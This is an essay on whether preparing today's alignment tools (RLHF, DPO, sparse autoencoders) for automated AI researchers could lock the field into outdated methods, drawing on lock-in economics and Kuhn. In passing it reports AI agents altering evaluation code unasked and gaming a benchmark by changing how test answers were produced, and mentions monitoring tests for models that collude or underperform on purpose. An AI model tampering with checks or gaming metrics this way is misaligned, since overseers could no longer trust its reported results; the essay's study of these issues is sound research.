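# Paradigm lock-in from preparing today's alignment methods for automated research

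## Preparing alignment research for AI agents to carry on

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend. Some alignment researchers have planned for several years to hand much of this work to AI, and as of late 2026 AI agents do some of it. These agents are programs, built on language models, that write code and run experiments by themselves. An automated researcher is an agent that also proposes ideas and builds on its results with little human help. Alignment researchers are now preparing code, datasets, metrics and project plans for such agents to take over. Paradigm lock-in is the risk that this preparation will keep the agents using today's methods when different ones are needed.

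*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) treats user intent as both explicit, such as wanting an instruction followed, and implicit, such as wanting a truthful and harmless answer. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, aims at neither. It teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text, and a good prediction may be false, toxic or useless to the person asking. A large part of alignment research therefore trains the model further to change what it does. Another part, interpretability, tries to explain what happens inside the model. In much of the discussion about automation, the dominant methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for further training and sparse autoencoders for interpretability.

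### Training on preferences

RLHF starts from a model that already answers questions instead of just continuing text. Developers create this model by fine-tuning (further training) on written examples of good answers. RLHF itself then takes three steps.

First, people rank several answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to do this, and the rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

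Second, developers fit a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score, $r(x,y)$. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, the usual assumption is that the scores predict people's choices by the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

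The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to fit its predictions to the recorded comparisons as closely as possible.

Third, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

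$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this step. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' output probabilities have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The price is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Push hard enough on the score alone, and the model ends up with answers that score well and that people do not like.

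RLHF became famous because labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with it to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, not with human values in general.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback is one of several close variants of RLHF. It uses a language model instead of people to make the comparisons. Lambert says a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while AI data is the reverse.

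Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known form of AI feedback. Its developers write a set of principles, called the constitution, and use them twice. First, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle, and the developers fine-tune on the rewritten answers. Then a model chooses the better of two answers by the same principles, and those choices replace human comparisons in RLHF.

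Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Its inventors noticed that the best possible solution to the maximisation above has a known form, and that the form can be turned around to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

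$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on this loss widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities, relative to the frozen copy.

These variants differ in who makes the comparisons and how training uses them, but they share the premise that judgements about which output is better can provide the information alignment needs. RLHF has become one of several training stages after pretraining. Lambert lists it beside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics.

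### Sparse autoencoders

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token it reads. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to break these activations into parts that a person can understand. This approach rests on two hypotheses. The first is that a model represents each meaningful concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model fits in more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If both are right, each activation should be roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set, which SAEs are meant to find.

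An SAE is a small network with two layers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version they used at Anthropic. The first layer, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for each of many candidate features, setting negative values to zero. The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from those strengths:

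$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which charges for every feature in use and so pushes most strengths to zero. Without it the network could spread each activation over all its features at once, and nobody would learn much from looking at them. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already applied a loss of the same two parts to Pythia-70M, a small open model.

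Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features included one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others connected with deception and sycophancy. Artificially strengthening or weakening a feature changed the model's output in ways that fitted the feature's meaning.

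They also called the loss "only a proxy for what we actually care about", namely interpretable features that explain behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether an SAE has recovered the true structure of the activations must be tested separately. The proxy is still convenient, because it let Templeton and colleagues treat the search for features as an ordinary machine learning problem and measure how steadily the loss fell as they used more computing power.

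### From Leike's plan to working tools

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, gave two conditions for fast progress: a basic system that works, if only barely, and a proxy metric that shows whether a change is an improvement. RLHF and SAEs meet both conditions, so a person or an AI agent can make small changes to them and keep the good ones. Earlier that year, Leike had proposed handing this kind of work over to AI.

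In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Leike proposed that people need only build a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones, rather than solve the whole alignment problem. He thought judging an alignment idea was easier than coming up with one, so researchers could sample a hundred ideas from a model, or a million, and pick the best. He saw skilled people as the scarce resource and expected automation to let organisations turn computing power directly into progress. The plan did not require humans to invent anything fundamentally new, since RLHF and its extensions might be enough to align the first such system.

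OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, adopted the plan and urged an early start. It also made two concessions that matter for lock-in: OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be sufficient for aligning artificial general intelligence, and most lessons from models like InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) might not be directly useful after a major discontinuity or paradigm shift.

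By 2025 the discussion had moved on to practical questions. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn (2025) distinguishes pipeline automation from research automation. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI carries it out. For example, a language model labels SAE features by reading the passages on which each feature is active and writing a short description. In research automation, AI takes over more and more of the research itself, including coming up with ideas. A simple case is an agent that trains SAEs with different activation functions (the rule the encoder uses to turn its sums into feature strengths) and compares the results.

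Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, ranks interpretability research projects by how hard they are to automate. Variations within a method are the easiest, followed by improvements to one step of a method. A new paradigm is by far the hardest, because it takes theoretical insight as well as competent execution, and researchers have struggled for years to say how they would judge one.

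Part of the preparation he recommends is building workflows that let developers plug in a new model on the day it appears. For monitoring, where one model watches another's actions, this means having tests ready that show whether the new model colludes with other models or underperforms on purpose. He also wants metrics that can sort thousands of machine-made proposals and withstand gaming. He suggests that in fields that automation will strongly affect, researchers spend a good part of their time writing well-scoped project plans for agents instead of carrying out the projects.

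*Automating AI safety: what we can do today* (2025) goes down to the level of files and folders. Its authors had put coding agents to work on interpretability. With PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, the agents made minor slips; with little-used interpretability packages they misunderstood how the whole thing worked. The remedies are correspondingly mundane:

- a package's code merged into one file that an agent can read in full
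- documentation that an agent can search
- guides compiled from the mistakes agents have actually made with a package
- benchmarks of safety research tasks, from printing the dimensions of a layer's output to replicating whole papers

The authors also built a sandbox for SAEs, a programming environment with ready-made model classes, training scripts and evaluation scripts. An agent can try a new variant by changing the loss or the architecture in a few places, without needing to understand the rest of the code. The evaluation files can be put off limits, because agents sometimes altered evaluation code without being told to.

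Datasets are further along because many were built for other purposes. Developers who want to run DPO can use a public dataset such as UltraFeedback, in which a strong language model rated other models' answers.

### The case for preparing now

People who favour this work start from how much research remains. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult research, perhaps in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. This is a reason to automate, but it does not by itself explain why anyone should begin preparing before the agents are good enough, since better agents could presumably write their own tools.

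Hobbhahn answers that AI speeds up thinking and coding far more than everything else. Improving hardware and physical security can take months or years, as can changing an organisation's habits or persuading a company to set aside computing power for safety when every team wants it. He considers it plausible that a period of three months to three years will largely determine whether AI becomes the best or the worst technology ever built. Work done beforehand would free time for decisions in that period.

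Hobbhahn also thinks of safety as a relay, in which AI system N helps to make system N+1 safer as soon as it can. If researchers are slow to use system N, they lose work it could have done, and its successor is less safe than it could have been. So he wants preparation to start at least a few months ahead, even though he expects later systems to supersede most of what people prepare.

*Automating AI safety* adds an estimate by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AI made safety research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another, and adoption delays and other frictions cancelled half the benefit, the gain would be about six extra years' worth of research. Greenblatt calls the scenario optimistic and the figures are guesses, but they show how much could depend on readiness. The same post suggests that a team facing a large engineering project might write a detailed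 plan for it, finish ten small projects over the next six months, and then let agents complete the large one in two months.

In April 2025, Hobbhahn doubted that existing AI could automate research, as opposed to pipelines. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working as automated researchers had found ways to reduce ten alignment failures, and that the best of these outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. There are now agents that can use the work prepared for them, so what that work contains can affect the research they do.

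Agents supplied with preference datasets, reward-model code and SAE sandboxes may keep refining RLHF and SAEs because the tools for that work are already in place. If more capable systems need a different kind of alignment method, a great deal of fast, cheap research could go into the wrong methods during the months or years that matter most.

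## What lock-in means and how the argument for it runs

Economists developed the idea that a group can get stuck with a tool because it happened to choose that tool early. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, calls a process path dependent when its outcome depends on earlier outcomes and not only on present conditions. Lock-in is narrower. In research, it means that a field keeps using one method after a better one has come within reach, because of what it has already invested in the first. A field can be path dependent without being locked in, since the method it started with may also be the best one.

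### How early choices settle an outcome

The standard model of lock-in comes from Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, though Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, already contained its mechanics. Two technologies, A and B, compete for a long line of adopters. Each adopter in turn picks the technology that benefits them more at that moment and keeps it. The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful to the next adopter as more people adopt it, for instance because earlier users have found its faults and engineers have fixed them.

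Half of the adopters naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. In the figures that Puffert takes from Arthur, an adopter who prefers A initially gets a payoff of 10 from A or 8 from B, while one who prefers B gets 8 from A or 10 from B. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. At first everyone chooses the technology they naturally prefer, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. Once the lead passes 20 adoptions, A's extra payoff outweighs the 2 points of natural preference, and adopters who prefer B choose A as well. From then on A's lead only grows. The same would happen for B if its lead passed 20, so one technology ends up with the whole market, and which one depends on who arrived early.

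Under diminishing returns, each adoption makes a technology less attractive to the next person, so adopters turn to whichever technology is behind, and the market settles near an even split whatever the order of arrival. Chance plays the same role under increasing returns, but there the effect of an early accident becomes permanent.

In that example neither technology is better overall, so it hardly matters which one wins. Arthur's other example does involve a loss. All adopters are now alike, and B improves three times as fast as A:

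| Previous adoptions of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and picks A. The eleventh compares 11 with 4, because nobody has used B yet. After 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, while B's would have been 31 if everyone had chosen it, even though each person made the best choice available. A subsidy of a little over 6 would have led the first adopter to choose B, but the ninety-first would need more than 15. This is why Arthur thought that small taxes and subsidies could not undo lock-in.

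Research methods probably have increasing returns too. One sign is that coding agents handle PyTorch better than little-used interpretability packages, since a tool's popularity makes it easier for the next agent to use. Puffert also cites two conditions from the economist Paul David: parts that only work together, and investments that are hard to reverse. Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has both. The training scripts, trained SAEs, feature labels and evaluation code fit one another, and most of them would be of little use to someone who stopped using SAEs.

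### When lock-in is an error

Arthur assumes that adopters look only at today's payoff and cannot wait, and that nobody owns the technologies. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued that his result depends mostly on these assumptions. If adopters knew all the payoffs in the table and expected many others to follow, they could all choose B from the start. If somebody owned B, the owner could sell it below cost to the first users and recover the money later. Ending up with A is an avoidable error only if someone knows, or could find out, that B is better, and nobody acts on it.

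Liebowitz and Margolis therefore separate three degrees of path dependence:

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but the resulting path is as good as any other.
- Second-degree: the path turns out to be worse than another, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret the choice, yet given what they knew it was not inefficient.
- Third-degree: the path is worse, and there was or still is a feasible way to recognise and reach a better one, which people did not take.

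Only third-degree path dependence counts as a failure, because in the other cases nobody could have done better with the knowledge and means they had. This test includes the cost of switching, so if moving everyone from A to B would cost more than B is worth, staying with A is efficient even if A looks inferior.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that third-degree cases are common, and economists still dispute the most famous candidate, the QWERTY keyboard. Puffert replies that the interesting cases usually involve poor foresight. When a technology is new and unproven, nobody knows how well each option will perform, and the choice may become permanent before anyone finds out.

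Alignment researchers cannot know the payoff of a method that nobody has invented, but this does not seem enough to make every lock-in to RLHF second-degree, meaning regrettable but no one's fault. The people doing the preparation do not have to know which method will win. It is enough that they can tell that a change may well be needed and that they could leave room for it with reasonable effort. OpenAI's 2022 doubts about RLHF show that the possible need for a change has been known for some time. If the expected loss from not leaving room is greater than the burden of leaving it, then failing to leave room is an avoidable error by Liebowitz and Margolis's own standard.

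Profit, Liebowitz and Margolis's main remedy for lock-in, works less well here. RLHF, DPO and SAEs are all public, so an investor who paid for the early development of a rival method could not count on earning the money back. However, a large AI company or funder can try out rival methods and benefit from everything it learns, which separate adopters cannot do. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by Robin Cowan in which a central planner does this with technologies of unknown merit. An organisation that directs thousands of automated researchers is fairly close to being such a planner.

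A method may be dominant because it is good, not because it is locked in. Current scores are not enough to tell which, because they mix the merit of the method with the amount of work people have put into it. Arthur remarks that when technologies improve with use, the superior one is superior partly because it was chosen. A fairer comparison gives both methods the same amount of labour, or measures how much each gains from the next unit of it. If RLHF still wins, it leads on merit. If it loses but the gain from switching wouldn't justify the effort, the field is right to stay. Lock-in is harmful when the dominant method loses on equal terms, switching would be worth the effort, and the field stays anyway.

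### Paradigms and techniques

The word "paradigm" owes its present use to Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his sense, a paradigm is a scientific achievement that a whole community recognises and uses for a time as its model of what problems and solutions look like. Most research is then what Kuhn calls normal science, which extends the paradigm and makes it more precise. He compares this work to solving puzzles, because someone doing a jigsaw, for example, can assume that a solution exists and knows roughly which kinds of moves lead to it.

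Kuhn thought confidence in a paradigm was useful because it lets scientists study a small part of nature in a depth they would never reach if they kept reopening the foundations. In one of his examples, Newton's theory had for sixty years predicted only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth, and a few people proposed changing the law of gravitation. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory. Kuhn concludes that "retooling is an extravagance" to be kept for occasions that demand it. Even when a paradigm is in trouble, scientists do not drop it until they have another to put in its place.

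Kuhn believed that normal science eventually corrects itself. As important puzzles resist solution, scientists lose confidence, loosen the rules and start to consider alternatives. In alignment, this correction depends on failures being visible. If a system trained with RLHF behaves badly in ways its raters cannot see, its score stays high and researchers have no stubborn puzzle to make them doubt the method.

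The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes a wide and a narrow sense of "paradigm". In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a community shares, including its theories, values, instruments and metaphysics. In the narrow sense, it is one exemplary piece of work from which researchers take new puzzles, ways to approach them, and a standard for judging the answers.

In the narrow sense, much of the work on RLHF belongs to a paradigm. InstructGPT gave researchers a procedure to copy, a standard of success (which answers people prefer) and further puzzles to solve, such as how to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward model. SAE research is similar, and its standards include reconstruction error and sparsity. DPO and new activation functions for SAEs are better described as techniques, because each changes one step and keeps the same problem and standard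 of success. RLHF itself is only a technique for a developer who uses it as one training stage among several and does not expect judgements about outputs to provide all the information alignment needs. In the wide sense, neither RLHF nor SAE research is a paradigm for alignment as a whole, because alignment researchers do not agree on what a solution would look like.

The distinction between a new technique and a new paradigm matters because a new technique can usually be judged by the old tests, while a new paradigm may bring its own standard. Kuhn thought that rival paradigms lack a common measure. For example, an agent that hill-climbs on reconstruction error may well find a better SAE, but it will not find an interpretability method that reconstructs nothing, because such a method earns no credit on that metric.

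### A model with two methods

A small calculation shows how preparation and the choice of what to fund interact. Suppose that one test can score two methods, A and B, from 0 to 100, and that after $n$ units of labour they reach

$$A(n) = 60 - 40\,(0.98^n), \qquad B(n) = 100 - 95\,(0.98^n)$$

The numbers are invented. Method A's score starts at 20 and can approach 60, while method B's starts at 5 and can approach 100. Each unit of labour closes 2% of the gap between a method's score and its ceiling.

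Without preparation, B passes A's starting score of 20 after about 9 units of work. If people put 50 units into A before the automated researchers arrive, A scores 45 and B needs about 27 units to pass it. A funder willing to back the lower-scoring method for 10 units would see B overtake A without preparation. With preparation, the same funder would see B reach only 22 against A's 45 and would probably give up.

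| | No preparation | 50 units of preparation on A |
|---|---|---|
| A's starting score | 20 | 45 |
| B's starting score | 5 | 5 |
| Units B needs to pass A's starting score | 9 | 27 |
| Score after 100 further units, all spent on A | 55 | 58 |
| Score after 100 further units, all spent on B | 87 | 87 |

The outcome depends on how people or agents assign the labour. One natural rule is to work on whichever method scores higher now. A is ahead, so it gets the first unit. That raises its score, so it gets every later unit too, and B gets none. After a hundred units A scores 58, whereas the same labour would have raised B's score to 87.

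This rule never funds B even without preparation, because 20 is already more than 5. So preparation does not always cause the lock-in. A field that only funds the current leader would be locked in anyway, and preparation just raises its final score from 55 to 58. Preparation does harm when people would otherwise have given the weaker method a limited trial, because it makes the necessary trial three times as long.

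Another rule is to fund whichever method would gain more from the next unit. A already has 50 units, so its next unit would add about 0.3 points, while B's would add 1.9. B therefore gets the first 93 units, which take it past 85, before A gets any. Without preparation, B would have got only the first 43. Under this rule, preparing A sends more labour to B, because A has less left to gain.

The better method can depend on how much time is available. If all the labour must go to one method and there is little of it, A is the better choice because B starts slowly. Without preparation, B is better if more than about 16 units of labour are available. Preparation raises that threshold to about 35. Someone who expects the decisive period to be short may therefore have good reason to stick with A.

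The outcome also depends on how much of the preparation is useful to both methods. If half of the 50 units carried over to B, as work on a shared test or dataset might, B would start at about 43 and need fewer than three units to pass A.

Real funders have a harder task because they cannot see the ceilings, and they cannot learn how fast B improves until someone works on it. A method can also improve quickly for a while and then stall, and there may be no single test that scores both methods fairly.

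### Two warnings about AI and normal science

*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes the whole of science in similar terms. Possible frameworks form a landscape, and a framework sits higher the more it fails to predict, the harder it is to compute with and the more it obscures. Scientists move downhill by small improvements, as gradient descent does in machine learning. They can reach a point where no small change helps, even though a quite different framework would be better. Habits of thought, mathematical tools and institutions such as peer review then keep them there.

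Mabrok fears that AI could deepen such a local optimum. If AI mostly speeds up work inside the present framework, that framework becomes more productive and leaving it means giving up more. Mabrok thinks the great majority of AI work in science does this, but offers no count.

The two-method calculation suggests that AI makes the optimum harder to leave only if it helps the established method more than its rivals, for example because the tools and data fit that method. If AI speeds up work on every method equally, B still needs 27 units to catch up, but those units take less time than before. Mabrok also gives several reasons why AI might help scientists escape. Its training data contain abandoned ideas as well as successful ones, and it has no career to protect or doctorate in one particular formalism. Likewise, an automated alignment researcher has not spent years working on SAEs, though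 it may well start with existing SAE code.

Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in *The Denario project*, which describes a set of cooperating AI agents that can take a research project from the first idea to a draft paper. They worry about a slump into "perpetual normal science", in which agents keep extending what is already known and paradigm shifts become rarer. This could happen because different agents learn from much the same literature, careers reward quick, conventional papers, and later models will train on the papers that earlier ones wrote. They think better agent design and a continued role for human scientists could prevent this. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will instead bring on a paradigm shift by combining ideas from distant fields.

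Both warnings are about science in general and attribute the problem to how people train and use AI. The worry in alignment is also that researchers are now choosing the tools, data and metrics the agents will start with.

### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument, the worry needs all of the following:

1. Preparation is largely method-specific. Most of the code, data, metrics and plans will be useful only to agents that go on working with RLHF, SAEs or close relatives of them.
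2. Preparation steers automated researchers. They do more work on a method when people have made that work easy.
3. Automated researchers seldom leave a method unprompted.
4. The field could not switch in time, even after it became clear that it should.
5. Current methods are not enough to align the systems that matter most.

If all five hold, preparation makes it more likely that the field will still be refining inadequate methods when it needs adequate ones. Two further assumptions are easy to miss. A better method must exist and be possible to find, because otherwise the field loses nothing by staying with its current ones. There must also be another way to prepare that keeps most of the benefits, or lock-in is bad luck rather than an avoidable error.

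The argument needs all five premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. This figure is too crude to rely on, because the premises are not independent and each can be partly true. An agent that readily follows the tools it is given probably also seldom abandons them. If preparation is half method-specific, the argument is weaker but still has some force.

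If preparation is mostly method-neutral, it helps a new method as much as an old one. Researchers could use tests for deception, for instance, to score any training method meant to prevent it. Agents might still be conservative, as Denario's developers fear, but preparation would not be the cause, and more preparation could even make switching methods easier.

Suppose instead that the agents choose their own problems and write whatever tools they need, so preparation does not steer them. Then building SAE sandboxes and preference datasets at worst wastes time that could have gone into other work.

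If automated researchers abandon a method without being prompted once progress slows, they behave like a funder who backs the faster-improving method. Preparation would then influence which method they start with and perhaps delay their switch to another, but it would not determine which method they end up using.

Agents might also keep using the current approach until people tell them to switch. This would do little harm if the field could switch quickly. B's 27 units are a serious obstacle if they take two years but hardly an obstacle if they take a weekend, which automated labour could make more realistic than ever. Even then, the field would lose the work it did before the switch, and someone would have to notice in time that a switch was needed.

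Finally, current methods may be enough. In that case, agents that keep improving RLHF are doing what they should, and time spent on alternatives is mostly insurance. Leike's plan needs the methods to work only for the first AI able to take over alignment research, not for every future system. If RLHF and its extensions can do that, the fifth premise is false, but the plan still relies on that AI being willing and able to move away from the methods that produced it.

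## How codebases, datasets and metrics can steer automated researchers

People preparing for automated researchers mostly supply code, datasets and metrics. They also write the papers that agents read and decide which proposals get computing power. Each of these can influence a different choice an agent makes.

### Starting code

An agent that has working code for one method can run another experiment on that method with little extra work. A minimal example is autoresearch, a prototype by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. As *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes it, an agent edits one training script, runs it for five minutes, reads a single score and then keeps or reverts the change. The agent can find changes that fit in the script and improve the score within five minutes, but it can't pursue even a very good idea that needs a week of data collection.

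In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026), the interpretability researcher David Chanin describes running Anthropic's model Claude in a similar loop to improve SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activations with known features. A program can therefore check whether an SAE feature is active exactly when the true feature is, and combine misses and false alarms into an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. Claude raised the score from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and to 0.97 within another day with occasional input from Chanin.

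Some of the improvements, such as starting training with many active features and gradually lowering the number, were already options in Chanin's code. Chanin had hinted at others, and doubts that Claude would have thought of all of them alone. Cost also mattered, because training an SAE on the artificial data took about 20 minutes on one GPU, while properly testing a single change on a real language model could easily cost over $1,000. The fast progress was on artificial data, and Chanin had not yet shown that it carries over to real language models.

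Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, report a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. Their system, from the company Sakana AI, gives coding agents a task, a starting program and an evaluation program. In one task, the agents started from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and had to improve a language model's performance on maths problems. The best program raised accuracy on unseen problems from 47.8% to 68.0% by tuning settings and combining published refinements of GRPO and its relatives, not through a new mechanism. The paper reports no runs from different starting code, so GRPO may simply have been the right thing to refine.

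Starting code matters less when agents can quickly write their own. If a new pipeline takes an hour to write and each experiment takes 20 minutes, keeping the old code saves enough time for three experiments. If each experiment takes a week, the hour saved is negligible. Agents should therefore be most likely to keep existing code for small, fast experiments, which are also the ones best suited to automated loops.

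### Datasets in one method's format

A dataset can determine which training signal an agent uses. An agent with a preference dataset can fit a reward model or run DPO with very little work. It can also fine-tune on the chosen answers alone, or keep only the prompts. But a pair of answers alone doesn't record why one was better, or whether the model's reasons for giving it would also lead to good answers in other situations. An agent whose idea depends on that information has to collect new data.

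Trained SAEs can steer automated researchers in much the same way. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) points out that public collections such as Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, let researchers experiment without training an SAE first. This saves an agent a lot of work, but only if it studies SAE features.

The effect is weaker if people keep the original data. They can convert ratings with written reasons into chosen and rejected pairs, but they can't recover the reasons from the pairs. Agents can also generate new data, and Lambert's figure of less than a cent per AI comparison suggests that the format of old data will matter little where AI judgements are good enough. It will matter more where a new method needs information from people.

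### Metrics in a method's own terms

In Lange and colleagues' system, a new program replaces an agent's best one only if it scores strictly higher. Any metric used this way determines which results the agent builds on. When the metric is defined in one method's terms, it also determines which proposals can be scored.

Suppose people tell an agent to lower an SAE's reconstruction error at fixed sparsity. If at most $k$ features may be active at once, the task is

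$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the strengths } f_i(x) \text{ above zero}$$

Every valid entry must supply feature strengths $f_i(x)$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The agent can change the encoder, the training schedule or the way the SAE enforces sparsity. It might conclude that SAEs are the wrong tool, but the evaluation program cannot score a proposal to abandon them, because the proposal contains neither feature strengths nor a reconstruction.

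Now suppose researchers give the agent a language model with a hidden objective, known only to the people who trained it, and score the agent on whether it can name that objective. The agent can look for suspicious SAE features, but it can also question the model, train a simple classifier on the model's activations, search the training data, or fine-tune the model and see what changes. If one of these works better than SAEs, the agent can drop SAEs without lowering its score.

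Lange and colleagues gave agents a task close to the SAE task. The agents started from a standard SAE that keeps only the $k$ strongest features, and had to improve reconstruction at fixed sparsity while preserving the language model's behaviour and the use of its features. In the run whose paper got the best review, the agent replaced the encoder with one that picks features over two rounds and then refines their strengths in four more steps. The new SAE's reconstruction error was 28.8% to 53.8% lower than that of comparable SAEs. But fitting took about 40 times as long, and the SAE did worse on a test of whether changing particular features has a targeted effect. Lange and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction does not establish better interpretability.

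*SynthSAEBench* had already shown that SAEs based on matching pursuit, which also picks features in rounds, can improve reconstruction without learning the true features. The worse result on the targeted test may not mean much either, because the test resembles Targeted Probe Perturbation, a metric in *SAEBench* (2025), the standard suite for comparing SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin found that scores on this metric get worse as an SAE trains for longer. He also compared four variants of one SAE design, and only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished them. When metrics are this noisy, researchers who keep building on whichever variant wins can put a lot of work into changes that are not improvements.

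The same target also steers human researchers. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin and Townsend (2026) replace the encoder's fixed activation function with a trainable one and report better reconstruction at equal sparsity. Their upgrade adds 20 parameters and takes 4 to 25 minutes to train on a consumer GPU. Agents can try many more such changes than humans can in the same time.

Using more metrics helps to some extent. *SAEBench* found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of features, were far better at separating concepts than other designs, despite slightly worse reconstruction. An agent scored on reconstruction alone would reject them. But adding more SAE metrics only broadens the range of SAEs an agent would consider.

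Agents sometimes game a metric. In two of three GRPO runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent changed how the language model answered test questions, for instance by taking a majority vote over several attempts. This raised the score without improving training. Gaming a metric in this way doesn't help a field find a better method.

### The literature

An agent's ideas depend partly on what it has read, in training or during a project. The GRPO refinements that Lange and colleagues' agents combined were available on the web and were probably also in the models' training data. If most papers on training for alignment are about RLHF and its variants, agents will find more ideas for extending RLHF than for replacing it.

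Reading can also lead an agent away from its starting point. The discovery that most impressed Chanin came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, an older field that also breaks signals into a few components from a large set. Claude found the paper online and gained a few percentage points by turning its algorithm into an SAE encoder, so the result was still an SAE. Chanin had never heard of the algorithm, but had told Claude to spend time on related fields before starting, which probably helped Claude find it.

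An agent's own earlier reports may also steer it. Claude tended to keep building on the first things that worked, and needed prompting to try something completely different. Chanin suspects this happened because Claude could see its earlier reports, and suggests hiding them or holding separate sessions for new ideas. Lange and colleagues' system can clear its shared memory at intervals for the same reason. Researchers can also measure how much published work influences an agent by comparing the ideas it proposes with and without a literature review in its workflow.

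### Approval and computing power

An agent may never get to run an unfamiliar proposal, because people can judge a familiar one faster and compare its expected result with known scores. The evidence that this matters for automated research is indirect. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) cites work on the US National Institutes of Health, where proposals written with AI help were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research.

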